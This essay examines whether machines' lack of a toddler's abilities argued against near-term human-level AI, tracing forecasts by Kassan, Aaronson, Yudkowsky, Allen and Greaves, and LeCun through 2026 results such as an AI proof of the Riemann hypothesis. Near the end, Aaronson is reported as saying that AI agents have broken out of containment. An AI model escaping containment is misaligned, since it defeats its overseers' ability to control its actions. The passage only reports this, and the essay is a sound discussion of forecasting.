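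Around 2009 a furry robot named Leonardo, built by Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT, could handle a physical version of the test with two boxes of snacks. One person left the room, and someone else swapped the snacks. When the first person came back and tried to open the wrong box, Leonardo worked out which snack they wanted and helped them get it. Its program kept a separate record of the world for each person and updated it only with events that person could have seen. The researchers used a motion-capture system to supply the positions of people and objects, which bypassed much of the problem of seeing, as the ten measurements had in the infant study.

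Language models take the test as a written story. The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, each with eight versions, including some in which the person's belief was true. A model got credit for a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solved in earlier studies. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT solved 20%.

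Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, objected that small changes to such stories could make the models answer wrongly. In one of Kosinski's stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who has never looked inside reads the label, so she should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and an earlier GPT model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. Ullman argued that a few failures like this should outweigh a good average, because a system that really reasons about what people can see would not make them. Kosinski argued that if psychologists accept the test as evidence about children, they should have a good reason before rejecting it for machines.

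Both have a point. Children who pass the test have also spent years dealing with people, and nobody has trained them on thousands of descriptions of it. But a wrong answer doesn't always mean the ability is missing. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs and hints, but did badly at recognizing when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Further questions suggested that it had usually worked out what the speaker didn't know, but avoided giving a definite answer.

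Another group gave models stories in which, for example, a shopper picks up a sealed can of moldy chips. The best models nearly always answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mold. The same models did much worse when asked whether the shopper would pay for the chips or report them, because they failed to use what the shopper knew to predict what the shopper would do.

The models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these and would probably answer the transparent-bag question correctly. Higher scores on written stories won't settle the dispute by themselves, because the writer has already picked out who saw what, while an eight-year-old in a room full of people has to notice it.

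### Did the abilities arrive in a child's order?

Machines gained these abilities only partly in the order that Brooks gave for children. Networks learned to name objects between 2012 and 2015, and to use language between about 2019 and 2023. Models began passing written tests about people's beliefs at almost the same time as they learned language, although Brooks put the two abilities four years apart. This makes sense, since the same models learned both from text. In 2026, robots still lack the dexterity of a six-year-old, although AI systems can prove important mathematical theorems. Moravec's paradox fits the slow progress of robots' hands, but it doesn't explain why vision improved so much earlier.

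(Children don't learn these things one after another either. A two-year-old is already grasping, talking and watching other people's faces, and Brooks's ages only say when each ability is good enough to be useful.)

A shortage of data explains some of what robots still can't do. The web already held billions of sentences and photographs when researchers needed them, but very few records of what hands do during chores. The rise from 9% to 56% in Figure's trials suggests that such records help a great deal, although a film of someone folding a towel doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

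Better hands would help too, but poor hands can't be the main reason robots lack dexterity. In 1977 Brooks programmed a robot arm whose hand was two parallel fingers that slid together and apart, and his company was selling essentially the same design in 2017. But he pointed out that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, which has two fingers and no sense of touch, is more dexterous than any robot hand ever built.

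Vision is not a solved problem for robots either. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) found that a mirror in the scene was enough to make robot-control programs fail. Without the mirror, at least three of the five programs succeeded at least 60% of the time on seven of eight tasks, including stacking blocks and folding cloth.

The best evidence that machines lack more than one ability comes from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), which put general-purpose AI models in control of robots. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 attempts at handling objects, and Anthropic's Fable in 45. No model completed a task that involved finding a place to sit and sitting on it, but they failed in different ways. Fable never found the target in its eight attempts. Astra found it in six, and in five of those it came within 20 centimeters and made a sitting movement, but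 never ended up properly seated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got that far in seven of its eight attempts.

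## How was the gap used as evidence against near-term human-level AI, and did the argument hold?

In 2008 no machine had any of the four abilities on Brooks's list. Several scientists and writers of the time concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. Most of them were responding to people who expected it within a few decades and had named a year.

### The early dates

Most of these years came from forecasts of the "singularity", the point at which minds smarter than any human's take over technological progress and nobody can predict what follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to these dates in notes for a 2010 lecture, *The Technological Singularity*. He noted that computers had reached petaflop speeds, about as Moravec had projected, but he put more weight on the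 number of separate routes that might lead to the singularity, including AI, ways of raising people's own intelligence, and computer networks.

Kurzweil gave more precise dates. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, quotes his expectation that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. (A machine passes if judges who hold typed conversations with it and with people can't tell which is which.) He predicted the singularity for 2045. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes a bet he made before the book appeared with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who bet that no computer would pass the test by 2029.

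Kurzweil reached these dates by extending trends. According to AI Impacts, he expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year and he thought models of the brain would follow close behind. At that rate, resolution would grow about 17-million-fold between 2005 and 2029. The step from scans to models is doubtful, because researchers could have a much sharper scan of a brain and still not know how it recognizes a cat.

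### What follows from a toddler's abilities

The argument against such dates runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine with human-level intelligence must be able to do at least what a toddler does, such as recognizing a cat.
2. No existing machine can do this reliably.
3. Nobody knows how to build one that can.
4. Human-level AI is therefore far off.

Step 1 is nearly true by definition if "human-level" means roughly the full range of what people do. Step 2 was true of cats and dogs until about 2014. Step 3 seemed true to nearly everyone.

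But the conclusion that human-level AI is far off doesn't follow. The first three steps show only that it is at least as far off as a machine that recognizes cats. That machine could be four years away or 400, so the argument also needs a premise about how long it will take to build.

One possible added premise is that a problem nobody knows how to solve will take a long time. Another is that there are many such problems and people will have to solve them one by one. Solving 100 problems at five years each would take 500 years, but if one method solves most of them, the total may be hardly longer than the time it takes to find that method. The disagreement was about these premises, although the people who used the argument seldom stated them.

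### No theory and no programs

Peter Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article in *Skeptic* magazine, makes the broadest version of the argument. Kassan was responding to Hawkins, whose new company had been in the newspapers the year before for its plan to reach human-level AI through neuroscience. He argued that there was no unifying theory of the brain, and that "we don't know what to build, much less how to build it". Biologists had fully mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm, which has about 300 neurons, but nobody had a working computer model of it.

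Kassan also compared machines with children. The MIT robot Cog was supposed to reach the level of a six-month-old and eventually that of a two-year-old. He wrote that it never behaved like a typical six-month-old, and that a two-year-old's behavior would require language, "thus far an insurmountable barrier" for AI. Programs also lacked common sense. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would have a human breadth of knowledge by 2001, but a year later the company's website still described him as "on the threshold of success". Kassan saw human-level AI as a receding mirage.

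The criticism of Cyc was fair, since the project missed its target dates and its method never worked well. But the failure of one method is weak evidence about others, and Kassan's case against neural networks depended on arithmetic that is worth checking.

Kassan put the number of connections in the human cortex at 10¹⁵, each needing at least 10,000 numbers to describe it, or 10¹⁹ in all. He compared this with an artificial network with three layers of 64 units, which he said had up to 17 million connections. Dividing the first figure by the second makes the cortex about 600 billion times more complicated. The 17 million equals 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, which is a mistake because the connections between layers should be added, not multiplied, giving only about 12,000. Correcting the error makes the gap more than a thousand times larger, which seems to help Kassan's argument.

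The 2012 network had 60 million weights, so by Kassan's measure the cortex was still about 170 billion times more complicated. Yet networks of that kind could recognize cats. The ratio may be relevant to how hard it is to copy a brain, but it was useless for predicting what a much simpler machine could do.

Kassan then estimated that, at one line of code per connection, a program simulating the cortex would need 25 million times as many lines as Microsoft Windows. He called the chance of finishing such a project "effectively zero". He considered that the program might be simple, with all the complexity in its data, but thought the distinction unimportant. The distinction turned out to be crucial, because nobody had to write the 2012 network's weights by hand.

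He also wrote that even unlimited computing power would not help, because "there aren't any programs" to run on it. Like Hawkins and George a year later, he overlooked LeCun's networks.

### Describing a robbery

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity in June 2008, the month after Roadrunner's record. In one of its articles, *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi (2008) proposed a test in which a machine has to describe a picture. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*. The machine should recognize a liquor store and a robbery, identify the objects and their locations, and explain that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him. To pass, it would have to describe any scene so well that a judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

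They wrote that no program came close and that image understanding was still one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Programs could read ZIP codes and pick out pedestrians, but they failed when the task changed slightly. Some of the best vision systems performed worse when researchers moved them from cloudy New England to sunny California.

Unlike Kassan, Koch and Tononi proposed a test for consciousness, which they thought machines would eventually have, and gave no date for human-level AI. They were pessimistic only about reaching it through a detailed simulation of the brain, which they did not expect to provide the necessary insights within the next few decades. They also distinguished labeling the objects in a picture from understanding the scene, which others treated as the same task. They expected a program to label thousands of common objects "very soon", but said this would still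 be far from understanding. For example, a program with a rule that a man, a gun and a frightened customer mean a robbery might raise the alarm over a five-year-old with a toy pistol.

That was a good forecast. Networks could name 1,000 kinds of object by 2012, and programs that described photographs in whole sentences followed about two years later. By 2026 general-purpose models routinely explain what is happening in a picture and why. They probably do not match people on every possible scene, but nobody now disputes that some come close. Few people take this ability as proof of consciousness.

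The abridged version of IEEE Spectrum's report *The Singularity* (2008) includes an article by Brooks that starts from the same premise, that any true general intelligence would need his four childhood abilities. But Brooks drew a much weaker conclusion. He wrote that building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected that machines with humanlike minds would not arrive before 2030. His range is wide because he didn't assume that an unsolved problem must take a long time to solve.

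### Easier questions first

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, made the argument most clearly in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's book. His most important reason for not spending his life on the singularity was that there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions that we already don't know how to answer". He had the same reason for not working on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Aaronson wrote that when a question is too hard, a theorist learns to look for an easier one that somebody will have to answer first anyway.

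The post doesn't mention cats or say what the easier questions in AI were. A reader suggested vision in the comments, quoting a textbook's foreword. According to the foreword, leading experts in the 1960s thought making a computer see was a summer project for a student, and 40 years later nobody had done it.

Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", with "the obvious potential for black swans", meaning rare surprises that upset all expectations. He had cut the black swan phrase from his first draft and restored it after another reader, Michael Vassar, objected to the guess. Vassar could think of only a few goals people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and practically none that had taken millennia.

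The restored phrase makes the forecast conditional. Aaronson explained that his guess assumed no such surprise, and that this was "far from a safe assumption". The networks of 2012 don't refute such a forecast, since they arguably were the surprise. But we can also learn very little from it about when human-level AI will arrive. Elsewhere in the post he was less guarded, and wrote that he was not at all convinced the singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300.

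Aaronson disagreed with Kassan's view that AI had failed. He had worked in the field as a student and thought it was making exciting progress. He wrote that nothing in the history of science suggests that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its final goal within our lifetimes.

William Newman, also in the comments, reached a much earlier date using the rule of thumb that new kinds of software usually appeared within about a decade of affordable hardware that could run them. Judging by the number of genes involved, he thought the design of a baby's brain was probably no more complicated than that of the Unix operating system. If Moravec was right about the brain, the hardware would be there in the 2010s, so the design should not take much longer than the 2020s. The estimate is rough, and a gene count may badly understate the difficulty. But Newman at least gave a reason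 to expect an unsolved problem to take a particular length of time, which Aaronson's post did not.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* with *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which focuses on step 3, that nobody knows how. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

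They argued that brain science would have to speed up enormously to reach the singularity on Kurzweil's schedule. They thought it was more likely to slow down because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further. AI programs also remained narrow. A chess program couldn't use its skill to play any other game, and a medical program full of facts about the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

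AI Impacts objected that these arguments were all qualitative. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, human-level AI may still arrive by a particular year, and one can't tell without measuring both how fast progress is and how far it has to go. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the arguments in the book.

In a reply the same month, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), the writer Lincoln Cannon pointed out that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had written that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition" nobody could create the necessary software. Their claim proved wrong within a year, at least for recognizing objects. The Toronto group had no new theory of how people see, and nobody could have predicted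 what the middle layers of their network would compute.

However, Cannon and Kurzweil both expected the models to come from scanning brains, and the networks that recognized cats owed almost nothing to brain scans. The critics, who had ruled out brain scanning, were also wrong to think it was the main route.

### People who noticed the gap and concluded something else

The psychologist Steven Pinker's dismissal of the singularity, in the same 2008 issue, often appears alongside these arguments, but it has different grounds. Pinker wrote that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and recalled the domed cities, commuter jet packs and nuclear-powered cars that people imagined when he was a child. His argument rests on the poor record of futurists, so it would have been just as strong if computers had recognized cats perfectly in 2008, and the later success of computer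 vision does not refute it. Pinker's remark that processing power can't magically solve every problem is more relevant to the gap, but he didn't use it to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Hawkins, whose version of the claim is the most quoted, used it to argue against existing AI methods. He reasoned that children do easily what computers can't do at all, so researchers must be building the wrong kind of machine and should find out how the cortex works. He never doubted that intelligent machines were possible. Kassan quotes his conclusion, "Yes, we can build intelligent machines", to attack it. According to IEEE Spectrum, Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, although he rejected the idea of runaway growth. He also expected machines that were superhuman mathematicians before humanlike robots.

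The inference against existing methods was about half right. The vision programs of 2004 did have to be replaced, and their replacement learned from examples, as Hawkins had said it should. But it was an improved version of a neural network from the 1990s, and Hawkins's theory of the cortex played no part in it. His guess about the order of events has held up very well. Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, made a similar guess in the same report. Moore was skeptical of the singularity partly because he thought human development involved much more than intellect, such as skillful fingers, and he didn't see how machines would close that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than people.

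### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing for years about the dangers of superhuman AI, answered Aaronson in the fourth comment on *The Singularity Is Far*. He said that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with "a positive knowledge of its difficulty and temporal distance". He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or 500. He wrote that flight and atomic energy seemed 50 years off or impossible a hundred years before people achieved them, and still seemed so five years before.

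Aaronson disputed the history, arguing that physicists in the 1930s understood fairly quickly that a bomb was possible and that building one would mean turning a whole country into a factory for enriching uranium. The main thing they couldn't foresee was the war that made a country do it. This is a good objection, because it shows that experts sometimes do know roughly how far away something is, when they can list what remains to be done.

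Nobody had such a list for cats and dogs. Microsoft's vision experts thought a program would need a significant advance to do well on Asirra, but Golle's program did well with standard tools only months later. Allen and Greaves published their article a year before the Toronto group's network won the ImageNet contest. Computer vision therefore looked much the same one year before a success as it did ten years before, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's reply.

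The same reply counts against confident early dates, because people who don't know how to build something can't tell whether it is near or far off. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that ignorance means a "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other" and that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was no use for predicting AI. Kurzweil's calculation therefore doesn't support his date of 2029, although the date may still turn out to be right.

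Aaronson had a fair answer to this too. He said he had not claimed to know much, and had only given the sort of probability that anyone who reasons about the future must have. A person who knows nothing about the timing still has to decide how seriously to take the next 20 years.

In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, Aaronson said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know whether to think in tens, hundreds or thousands of years. It helps to put numbers on this. Suppose that human-level AI was between one and 10,000 years away in 2008, and that each factor of ten was equally likely. There are four of them, so each gets 25%:

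| Time from 2008 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 years | 25% |
| 10 to 100 years | 25% |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 25% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 years | 25% |

On these assumptions, there was an even chance of human-level AI within a century, and the chance of it by 2029 was log₁₀(21)/4, or about one in three. The range is arbitrary, and a different one would give different figures. But anyone who was really uncertain about the exponent could not reasonably treat the next few decades as safe, or share Kurzweil's confidence in 2029, which on these figures had a two-in-three chance of being too early.

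The two also disagreed about what sort of problem AI was. Yudkowsky had written of "AI's key". Aaronson thought there was no such key, and that AI was more like cancer, a problem with "a million little keys", each leading to more. On that assumption, a list of unsolved problems adds up to centuries of work. This was a reasonable view in 2008, when vision, speech and language each had their own hand-designed tools. After 2012, neural networks trained on large amounts of data became the main approach in all three within about ten years. Nobody found the single brilliant insight Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind, but one family of methods worked on many of the problems Aaronson had expected to need separate keys.

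### What happened to the obstacles

Sermanet's program classified 98.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly in early 2014, less than six years after Aaronson's post and eight years after Kassan's article. Kassan had also used a pair of sentences in which a committee denies a group a parade permit, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated it. He argued that working out who "they" are takes potentially unlimited knowledge of the world, which a person would have to supply in a knowledge base. By the end of 2019, language models could solve most such puzzles without a knowledge base. Language, which Kassan considered an insurmountable barrier, remained a barrier until about 2023.

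The argument therefore failed where its proponents were most confident. They had chosen toddlers' abilities because these seemed like the minimum, and because decades of work had brought so little progress. Yet machines acquired several of these abilities in a small fraction of the "centuries" suggested, with manual dexterity the main exception.

This doesn't mean that human-level AI has arrived, or that the early dates predicted for it were right. Someone could have been wrong about computers recognizing cats and still be right that human-level AI was more than 20 years away. Judging that requires looking at what machines still can't do, including work that toddlers can't do either.

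### Theorems and ordinary work in 2026

In the comments under his 2008 post, Aaronson wrote that proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less would be a recognizable sign of superhuman intelligence. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved it, though this took much longer than a second. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

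The proof was one of many that autumn. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) counts 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, each solving a well-known open problem. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP differs from VNP, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Roughly, this means that a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications isn't enough to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, though it is enough for the closely related determinant. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP. It was the kind of easier prerequisite question that had put Aaronson off P versus NP in 2008.

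The results on ordinary work are very different. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. Measured against the employee standard, Anthropic's Fable averaged 82% and OpenAI's Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people.

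An AI company's models can prove the Riemann hypothesis but still can't write a report that a small research group would accept from its staff. The models Epoch tested were not the unreleased ones that found the proof, which may account for some of the difference. The gap probably also exists because a computer can check a proof, but no program can check in the same way whether a report has picked out the right findings. A model working on proofs can try an enormous number of approaches, both during training and afterward, and find out for certain which ones work.

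This gap also differs from the old one, when no machine came close to matching a toddler. The models are now compared with experienced professionals, and they reach 82% of a professional standard. But one organization's tasks are a small sample, and employers need workers who finish the job, which a robot that does nine of the ten steps in making a bed does not.

### What forecasters now expect

These are some of the forecasts made between 1993 and 2011, along with two from 2026. They don't all refer to the same event, so the predicted dates are only loosely comparable.

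| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993, 2010 | Singularity | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Brooks | 2008 | Humanlike machine minds | After 2030 |
| Hofstadter | 2008 | Singularity | Not for a couple of centuries |
| Aaronson | 2008 | Human-level AI | Centuries or millennia, barring surprises |
| Allen and Greaves | 2011 | Singularity | After 2045 |
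| Expert panel | 2026 | AI beats top professionals | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | AI beats top professionals | 2047 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events. The question was when AI will outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, assuming this happens this century. The dates are the median answers.

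If they are about right, human-level AI will arrive about 40 years after 2008. Aaronson's estimate of centuries would then be far too long and Kurzweil's 2029 far too early, at least for this demanding milestone. Allen and Greaves, who said only that it wouldn't happen by 2045, would be right. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), by an economist who reviewed Kurzweil's book skeptically in 2005, says that superhuman AI is, like fusion power, 20 years away. This is a joke about things that never arrive, but taken literally, it puts superhuman AI within about a year of Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

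Other forecasts are much earlier. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question about Kurzweil's bet, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance that a computer will pass at 85%. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, were later pushed back. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that the revised dates were the early 2030s for AI that does AI research by itself and nearer 2034 for superintelligence.

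The experts and superforecasters gave their dates before the autumn of 2026, and there is some reason to think that forecasters have been putting dates too late. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. That nine-year error fits what Yudkowsky had said about flight. But Epoch's results are a reason not to make every date earlier by the same amount, since progress on problems that a computer can check may not carry over to the rest of a professional's job.

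### What Aaronson has said since

Aaronson has revisited his forecast several times. In December 2023, after critics circulated his conversation with Yudkowsky, he conceded in *On being wrong about AI* (Aaronson, 2023) that he had been wrong not to take the possibility of dramatic progress within a decade more seriously.

Aaronson also argued in his own defense that Yudkowsky had not foreseen how well making neural networks larger would work, and neither had most AI experts. Kurzweil more or less had, but he had also made predictions so absurdly precise that it was hard to believe his method was sound. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle he could have used to predict this, because researchers still couldn't explain why the networks worked.

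Specialists who replied to the post had mostly been surprised too. In 2010, 2016 and even 2019, Ernest Davis, who helped build the Winograd test, had not expected the boom. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, recalled that the theory of 2010 seemed to rule out such progress with any foreseeable method. Peter Norvig, a former research director at Google, found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic, but admitted that many of the past ones had been accurate and that Kurzweil had predicted better than he had.

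Aaronson mainly regretted that he had demanded evidence from people who expected great change but not from those, like himself, who in practice assumed that things would stay much the same. He concluded that "one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse" for that assumption. The table of probabilities suggests the same correction, which also applies to Kassan and to Allen and Greaves.

Mark Srednicki, the first person to comment in 2023, still thought that nothing suggested superhuman AI was close. His benchmark was a program that could find the elementary proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts, and he noted that ChatGPT couldn't even multiply. Less than three years later, a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much harder statement about prime numbers.

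By September 2026 Aaronson had dropped most of the defense. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that skeptics like himself used to say they would worry if AI agents broke out of containment, or if AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems. Both had happened. He complains of people who respond to each new achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it, then name something else that AI can't yet do. The evening before the Riemann proof, a dinner guest asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and Aaronson warned against being sure of such things anymore.

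### Smarter than a house cat

Cats returned to the debate in the 2020s as a standard for machines to meet. In May 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to calls for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that researchers would first need at least a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. In interviews that year he said that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason and an ability to plan, and that language models lacked these.

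This argument has the same structure as the one from 2008: somebody has to solve an easier problem first, nobody knows how, and so the harder one can wait. LeCun made it even though his own networks had closed the earlier gap after most of the field had given up on them. But his conclusion was closer to Hawkins's than to Kassan's. He thought machines would eventually surpass people, and that language models were the wrong way to get there. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video.

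Yudkowsky's earlier reply also applies here, since we can't judge how long it will take to design a cat's mind from not knowing how to do it now. One of LeCun's own predictions shows the risk of trying. In a 2022 interview, he said that a language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By the following year, language models were answering such questions correctly.

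Another reply is that a machine doesn't have to match a cat before it surpasses people at something important. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on the Riemann proof, which was that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. Cats can't prove theorems or improve AI. LeCun's comparison assumes that machines must reach the level of a cat before they reach the level of a person. This is correct for a machine with the full range of human abilities, because people can do most of what cats do. But LeCun was answering people who were worried about control, and their worry requires only a machine that is better than people at planning, persuasion or computer security.

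Aaronson's complaint about moving targets is less fair to LeCun. The standard has risen since 2007, from recognizing a cat to being as capable as one, but LeCun has applied the same standard for years, and machines have not met it. Even with the best models of 2026, a robot couldn't find a seat and sit on it, which cats do routinely.
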